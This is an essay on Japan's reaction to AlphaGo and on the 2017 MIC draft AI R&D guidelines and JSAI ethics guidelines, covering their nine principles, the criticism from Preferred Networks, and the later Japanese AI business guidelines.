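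Another, more critical article in the series described funds that sell automatically when prices begin to swing by more than a set amount. This protects a single fund, but if many funds follow similar rules, they all sell at once and the market becomes more volatile. Nikkei called it ironic that a growing desire for safety should produce instability. The monthly gap between the high and low of its own share index, the Nikkei average, had averaged more than 1,600 yen over the past year, wider than after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. AlphaGo's matches could not reveal this danger, because it played one opponent at a time and did not have to act alongside thousands of similar programs.

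On 9 May the evening edition reported from New York on the rise of funds run by AI, which according to the headline were doing well even in a poor market. The funds were also competing for engineers, and the world's largest hedge fund and a British rival had hired people from Apple, IBM and Google. Nikkei treated AI here as a business short of staff, and many people in Japan were coming to see their own country's problem the same way.

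South Korea reacted fastest. Crowds in Seoul had watched the games on outdoor screens, and sales of Go boards rose. On 17 March, two days after the last game, the government announced it would invest 1 trillion won in AI over five years. Nikkei Asian Review covered the plan and its sceptics in April, for readers outside Japan. The plan made sense only if AI was useful well beyond Go, which the match had not shown, so there was good reason to ask whether the government had thought the plan through or was reacting to a national shock.

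### A story about Japanese industry

Lee's defeat was uncomfortable for Japan's industry too, although Japan had not lost a match. The country had an active computer Go community, and Ito and Muramatsu's tournament took place four days after Lee's last game, but Japanese programmers lacked Google's resources. Building AlphaGo took 50 graphics processors and about a month, the paper in *Nature* had 20 authors, and the version that played Fan ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. The university held its tournament for the last time in March 2017.

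Japan's shortage of deep learning specialists was harder to fix than its shortage of machines. *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* (2017), an article on Nippon.com, claims that hardly any Japanese university or research institute had such a specialist on its staff. Universities were starting programmes, but many of the professors in charge had spent their careers on older kinds of AI and were close to beginners in deep learning. Its writer had helped the trade ministry plan two sessions on deep learning for JSAI's conference in June 2016, and recalls an academic joking that nobody would come if the term was in the title.

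This account comes from an insider who wanted deep learning to get more money and respect. The article also dates Japanese research on thinking machines from the mid-1980s, which overlooks the Fifth Generation project of 1982. Japan was late to deep learning in particular, perhaps partly because its earlier commitment to machines that reason by logical rules had trained a generation of researchers in a different approach. Many of them worked on language and translation. In November 2016 Google switched its translation service to a neural network that learned from examples, and according to the article, the quality improved so much that Japanese researchers were astonished. For a business reader, this improvement was better evidence than the Go match had been that deep learning worked on other problems.

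The Yomiuri Shimbun, a general newspaper, had already pointed out this weakness in an editorial on 16 March 2016. It found Japanese companies' small presence in AI disturbing and called for young researchers to be trained quickly, noting that Japan produced only 2% to 3% of the world's research papers. The editorial went from the win at Go to AI's uses in cars, medicine and disaster warnings, much as Nikkei's reporters went on to finance. It did not claim that machines were overtaking human intelligence.

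The government reorganised its AI research the following month. MIC's research promotion office (2017) describes the changes in *総務省における人工知能の研究開発に関する取組みについて*, an article on the ministry's AI research. On 12 April Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told a meeting of ministers and business leaders that by the end of the fiscal year Japan would set goals for AI research and draw up a plan for turning it into products. The new Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council began work on 18 April under Yuichiro Anzai, the head of Japan's main agency for research grants. It coordinated the work of MIC, the education ministry and the trade ministry. Each ministry had a research institute with its own AI centre. The heads of the three centres now met in a joint committee, and a second committee brought in companies. The council chose to focus on productivity, health and care, transport, and security.

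The council came four weeks after Lee's last game, and the match may well have added urgency, but the policy was already under way. The cabinet had adopted a five-year science plan in January that gave AI a central place, and an MIC committee had been discussing AI and brain research since December 2015, before DeepMind announced the win over Fan. MIC's article does not mention AlphaGo, but it warns that losing the international race in AI would condemn Japanese industry to decline.

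MIC also wanted to do more than copy DeepMind. Alongside its work on principles for AI developers, the ministry requested money in the 2017 budget to develop AI based on brain science that could learn from small amounts of data. AlphaGo had needed 30 million positions before it began to play against itself. A method that needed far fewer examples would have suited Japanese companies, which had much less data than Google, but in January 2017 the method was still a research proposal.

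## The 2017 guidelines for AI developers and researchers

MIC's work on principles for AI developers led to draft guidelines, which an expert conference convened by the ministry published in July 2017. JSAI had adopted ethical guidelines for its members five months earlier. Web searches turn up no readable Nikkei report on either document, so it is unclear whether the newspaper presented them as regulation, diplomacy or ethics. The documents' wording and history do show which of these descriptions would have been accurate.

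### What a guideline is

A guideline sets out how people ought to act in some field. Nobody can fine or sue a company just for ignoring a non-binding guideline. A parliament passes laws, and courts enforce them. A technical standard is a detailed specification, such as the shape of a plug, that an engineer can test a product against. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, though a contract or a law can make one compulsory. A professional code covers the conduct of an organisation's members.

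MIC's *国際的な議論のためのAI開発ガイドライン案* (2017), "Draft AI R&D guidelines for international discussions", was a Japanese proposal for talks in the G7 and the OECD. Developers in 2017 therefore still had no official guideline to follow. According to the draft's preface, aiming at regulation would be inappropriate while the technology was still developing. The draft is best described as diplomacy, whereas JSAI's text is a professional code of ethics.

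### From a study group to a draft

MIC's chronology of the work begins in February 2015 with a study group on the future of increasingly intelligent information technology. A second group started a year later. It looked ahead to the 2040s and studied "AI networking", MIC's term for connecting AI systems to one another, and to other kinds of system, over the internet and similar networks.

The group divided AI networking into four stages. In the first, each AI system is online but works alone. In the second, systems cooperate. In the third, networks with sensors and moving parts work with people's brains and bodies to extend human abilities. In the fourth, people and AI networks coexist throughout society. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), the draft of the report that accompanied the guidelines, applies the first two stages to a disaster. A drone working alone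 could find survivors whom human searchers cannot reach. Linked systems could plan the whole rescue and update the plan minute by minute, but they might also leave out people who do not use AI or give them lower priority.

The emphasis on connections suited MIC, which is in charge of telecommunications, and gave it a reason to raise the issue abroad, since a fault in a networked system can immediately cause harm in another country. On 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. According to Tsuchiya (2018), a presentation to a UN-backed forum, Japan handed out eight tentative principles before the MIC minister, Sanae Takaichi, made her proposal. The other countries agreed to keep discussing principles for AI development, with help from the OECD, but did not adopt Japan's eight.

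The Conference toward AI Network Society replaced the second study group in October 2016. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired it. The conference's June 2017 summary lists lawyers, economists and AI researchers among the members, as well as senior people from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The conference and its two subcommittees had met 15 times by June 2017.

In December 2016 MIC's staff gave the conference an issues paper, and the public could comment on the main questions until the end of January. An international symposium at the University of Tokyo followed in March. Speakers came from the OECD, the European Parliament and American AI companies, and participants broadly agreed that the rules should be non-binding. A second round of comments, from 14 June to 7 July, led to minor changes. The conference dated its final draft 28 July 2017.

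### The nine principles

The eight principles from Takamatsu had become nine. The conference added collaboration, which concerns whether different AI systems can work together.

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work with one another |
| Transparency | Pay attention to whether people can check inputs and outputs and explain results |
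| Controllability | Pay attention to whether the system remains controllable |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through its moving parts |
| Security | Pay attention to the system's security |
| Privacy | Take care that the system does not violate anyone's privacy |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| User assistance | Take care that the system supports users and offers them suitable choices |
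| Accountability | Try to be accountable to users and others with a stake in the system |

Controllability covers work both before and after release. Developers should first try to verify that the system is formally consistent and validate that it is fit for its purpose. They should then consider whether a person, or another AI system that people can trust, could supervise it effectively and step in. MIC's issues paper of 13 December 2016 gives stopping, disconnecting and repairing a system as examples of stepping in. For AI whose risk of escaping control is high or uncertain, it also proposes that developers test the system in a closed laboratory, with no outside connection, before anyone uses it in society.

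Under the transparency principle, people should be able to check an AI system's inputs and outputs and get an explanation of its results. For a system that assesses loans, a developer might keep a record of each applicant's data and the decision, and make sure the bank can give a reason for a refusal. The principle does not require the developer to publish source code, algorithms or training data, and it allows for trade secrets. MIC's staff knew that explaining results would be the harder part. Their issues paper mentions the "black box" problem of deep learning, in which a network's many adjusted connections do not provide a reason a person can follow, and it calls for explanations only as far as they are technically and economically feasible.

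The safety principle in the guidelines covers physical safety in systems with actuators, the parts that turn a signal into movement, such as a robot's motors. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would largely fall outside it, since it has no moving parts. Developers should try to make the machine inherently safe, for instance by limiting its strength or speed, and to add functions that reduce the remaining danger. If a system has to make decisions affecting people's lives, bodies or property, as a self-driving car does, they should also try to explain the thinking behind its design to users.

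The wording became weaker between December and July. In the issues paper, developers were to "ensure" controllability and transparency, whereas in the final draft they "pay attention" to them. The detailed explanations often include phrases such as "as far as possible in light of the technology". After the first round of comments, the conference decided to make clear that it was not setting mandatory standards. The weaker wording made the text easier to accept, but also made it hard to tell whether anyone had failed to follow it.

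The issues paper had also suggested ways to encourage compliance with the principles without making it compulsory by law. Governments could make compliance a condition for the AI they bought and the research they funded, which would have left companies that depended on public contracts little choice but to comply. An independent body could certify products, and the law could treat people who relied on a certified system as not negligent if it caused harm. The 2017 report's outline of the draft guidelines mentions none of these measures. It calls for governments to encourage dialogue and support research, and for standards bodies to publish recommended models.

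### One set of principles for all AI

The main objection to the draft was that "AI" covers too many different things for one set of principles. Preferred Networks (2018), a Tokyo deep-learning company, made this objection in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見*, an opinion dated 7 May 2018. The company addressed it to a new government council on principles for a "human-centred AI society", which first met the next day, but used MIC's draft as one of its examples.

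Preferred Networks distinguished three meanings of "AI". The first is artificial general intelligence, a machine that could deal flexibly and creatively with new problems. The company called this a hypothesis with no visible technical path. As an example, it cited a short story by an MIC team about a family in the 2030s with a humanlike household robot, and warned that debates based on fiction could distract people from realistic risks.

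"AI" can also mean information systems in general, and Preferred Networks thought MIC's draft used the term in this sense. The conference had defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or program during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. The company pointed out that ordinary software does this all the time. When someone types Japanese phonetically, the computer offers a list of possible characters and reorders it according to the person's earlier choices. Online shops likewise adjust what they show each customer. The company argued that if the principles were meant for all such systems, the draft should drop the word "AI" and set out principles for information systems.

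The remaining meaning of AI is systems built with statistical machine learning, including deep learning. Preferred Networks considered this a new way of building software that needed its own engineering methods, and wanted specialists who understood the technique to lead the discussion. It worried that rules made with one meaning in mind would be applied to the others, where they could destroy benefits or cause people to miss the real dangers. It did not reject principles altogether.

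The definition is also too narrow in one respect. Read strictly, it excludes the many neural networks that learn during training but do not change during use. The conference plainly wanted to include them, since it gave machine-learning software as an example.

A minority of the conference's members had argued that covering general AI in the guidelines was unnecessary, because nobody knew how to build it, and could restrict researchers' freedom. Some public comments asked for the guidelines to cover only AI with humanlike autonomy, while others wanted them to cover only specialised systems without such autonomy. MIC's staff had originally proposed leaving AI undefined.

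The conference had already replied in its 2017 report, ten months before the company's opinion. It treated AI differently from older software because learning can change a system in ways its developer cannot foresee. The conference mainly had specialised systems in mind, but it did not want to tie the text to one technique when the field was moving fast and experts disagreed about when general AI would arrive. It also thought that the line between specialised and general AI might be hard to draw, and that public fears about general AI needed an answer. To limit the burden, it exempted work in closed laboratories, let developers adapt the principles to their own technology, and left special rules for fields such as medicine to people in those fields.

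This reply addresses the burden on research better than the confusion of technologies. Non-binding guidelines that exempt laboratory research would stop few experiments. But the principles had to suit both a typing aid and a surgical robot, so they could include little that was specific to either. Another government panel had avoided part of this problem in its March 2017 report on AI and society, which covered only AI that already existed or was certain to arrive soon, and examined cases such as transport and manufacturing.

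Preferred Networks is not on the June 2017 member lists of the conference or its subcommittees. The lists do not show whether it had been a member earlier and left.

### JSAI and Article 9

JSAI's guidelines came from its ethics committee, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo. The committee presented a draft at the society's annual conference on 6 June 2016 and opened it to public discussion. It revised the text that December, took advice from ethics specialists, and made further changes before JSAI's board approved the guidelines on 28 February 2017. Matsuo and several others involved in the committee's work also sat on MIC's conference, so the two documents were hardly independent.

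The guidelines have nine articles. The first eight cover contributing to humanity, obeying laws and regulations, respecting privacy, fairness, safety, acting with integrity, responsibility to society, and talking with the public while continuing to learn. Members should try to act on them. They are mostly about how a researcher behaves, whereas MIC's principles are mostly about what a product can do.

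Article 9 requires AI itself to be able to follow the guidelines, just as JSAI's members do, if it is to become a member of society or something close to one. This is easy to read as science fiction, and the public was primed to do so because many people already pictured AI as having a self or feelings.

The 2017 report gives a drier account, citing an explanation Matsuo published with the guidelines. Article 9 is recursive in that researchers follow the guidelines when they make an AI, and the guidelines then apply to that AI. Elsewhere the conference cites the article as an example of planning for machines that might one day be as autonomous as people.

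The article is also conditional, in that AI must follow the guidelines to join society. It is not a prediction that AI will join, and compliance does not guarantee membership. It has little relevance to the AI of 2017, which could not meaningfully take responsibility or work on its own character. Preferred Networks' warning about fiction applies here to some extent, since an article about imaginary machines could attract more attention than the eight about real researchers. Still, applying the researchers' guidelines to their systems makes sense even if AI never joins society, because a researcher who must respect privacy should not build a system that violates it.

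### From draft to domestic guidance

The G7's ministers discussed AI again in Turin in September 2017. Their declaration, as Tsuchiya quotes it, supports a "vision of human-centric A.I.", similar to the Japanese conference's language, but the quoted passages contain no principles for developers. In *報告書2018（案）* (2018), the conference then proposed ten principles for the people and companies using AI. It kept to its non-binding approach, arguing that legislation might discourage development and use while both were at an early stage.

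The OECD adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019, and the G20, then chaired by Japan, adopted AI principles in June, according to MIC's timeline of its AI policy. The Japanese electronics industry association JEITA (2019) summarises the OECD's principles as covering inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safe and robust operation, and accountability. Several of these match MIC's draft, and Japan had brought the subject to the G7 in 2016. It is hard to say how much the OECD took from the Japanese text, since the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had also published similar ideas by early 2017.

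The 2017 draft, a proposal for foreign governments, later became part of the official advice to Japanese companies. In April 2024 MIC and the trade ministry published guidelines for businesses that develop, provide or use AI. According to the two ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), these combined and updated three existing guidelines: MIC's texts of 2017 and 2019, and the trade ministry's 2022 guidelines on AI governance. The overview lists the 2017 text as "AI development guidelines", without the word "draft", as does the timeline in a trade ministry official's slides, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino, 2024).

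Preferred Networks now describes its internal rules as "aligned with government guidelines" on its web page *AI Governance*. In April 2025 it also published a voluntary report on how it manages AI risks under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023. The company's opinion had never opposed guidelines as such, so this does not mean that it had changed its mind about the 2017 definition.

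Japan passed an AI law and adopted a basic plan for AI in 2025, but the guidelines for business remained in use. Under its terms of reference, a working group is to update the section on risks in version 1.2. The group reports partly to the AI governance panel of the Conference toward AI Network Society. The panel held its 29th meeting on 16 February 2026, according to MIC's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026). Sudo, who was still chair of the conference, attended.
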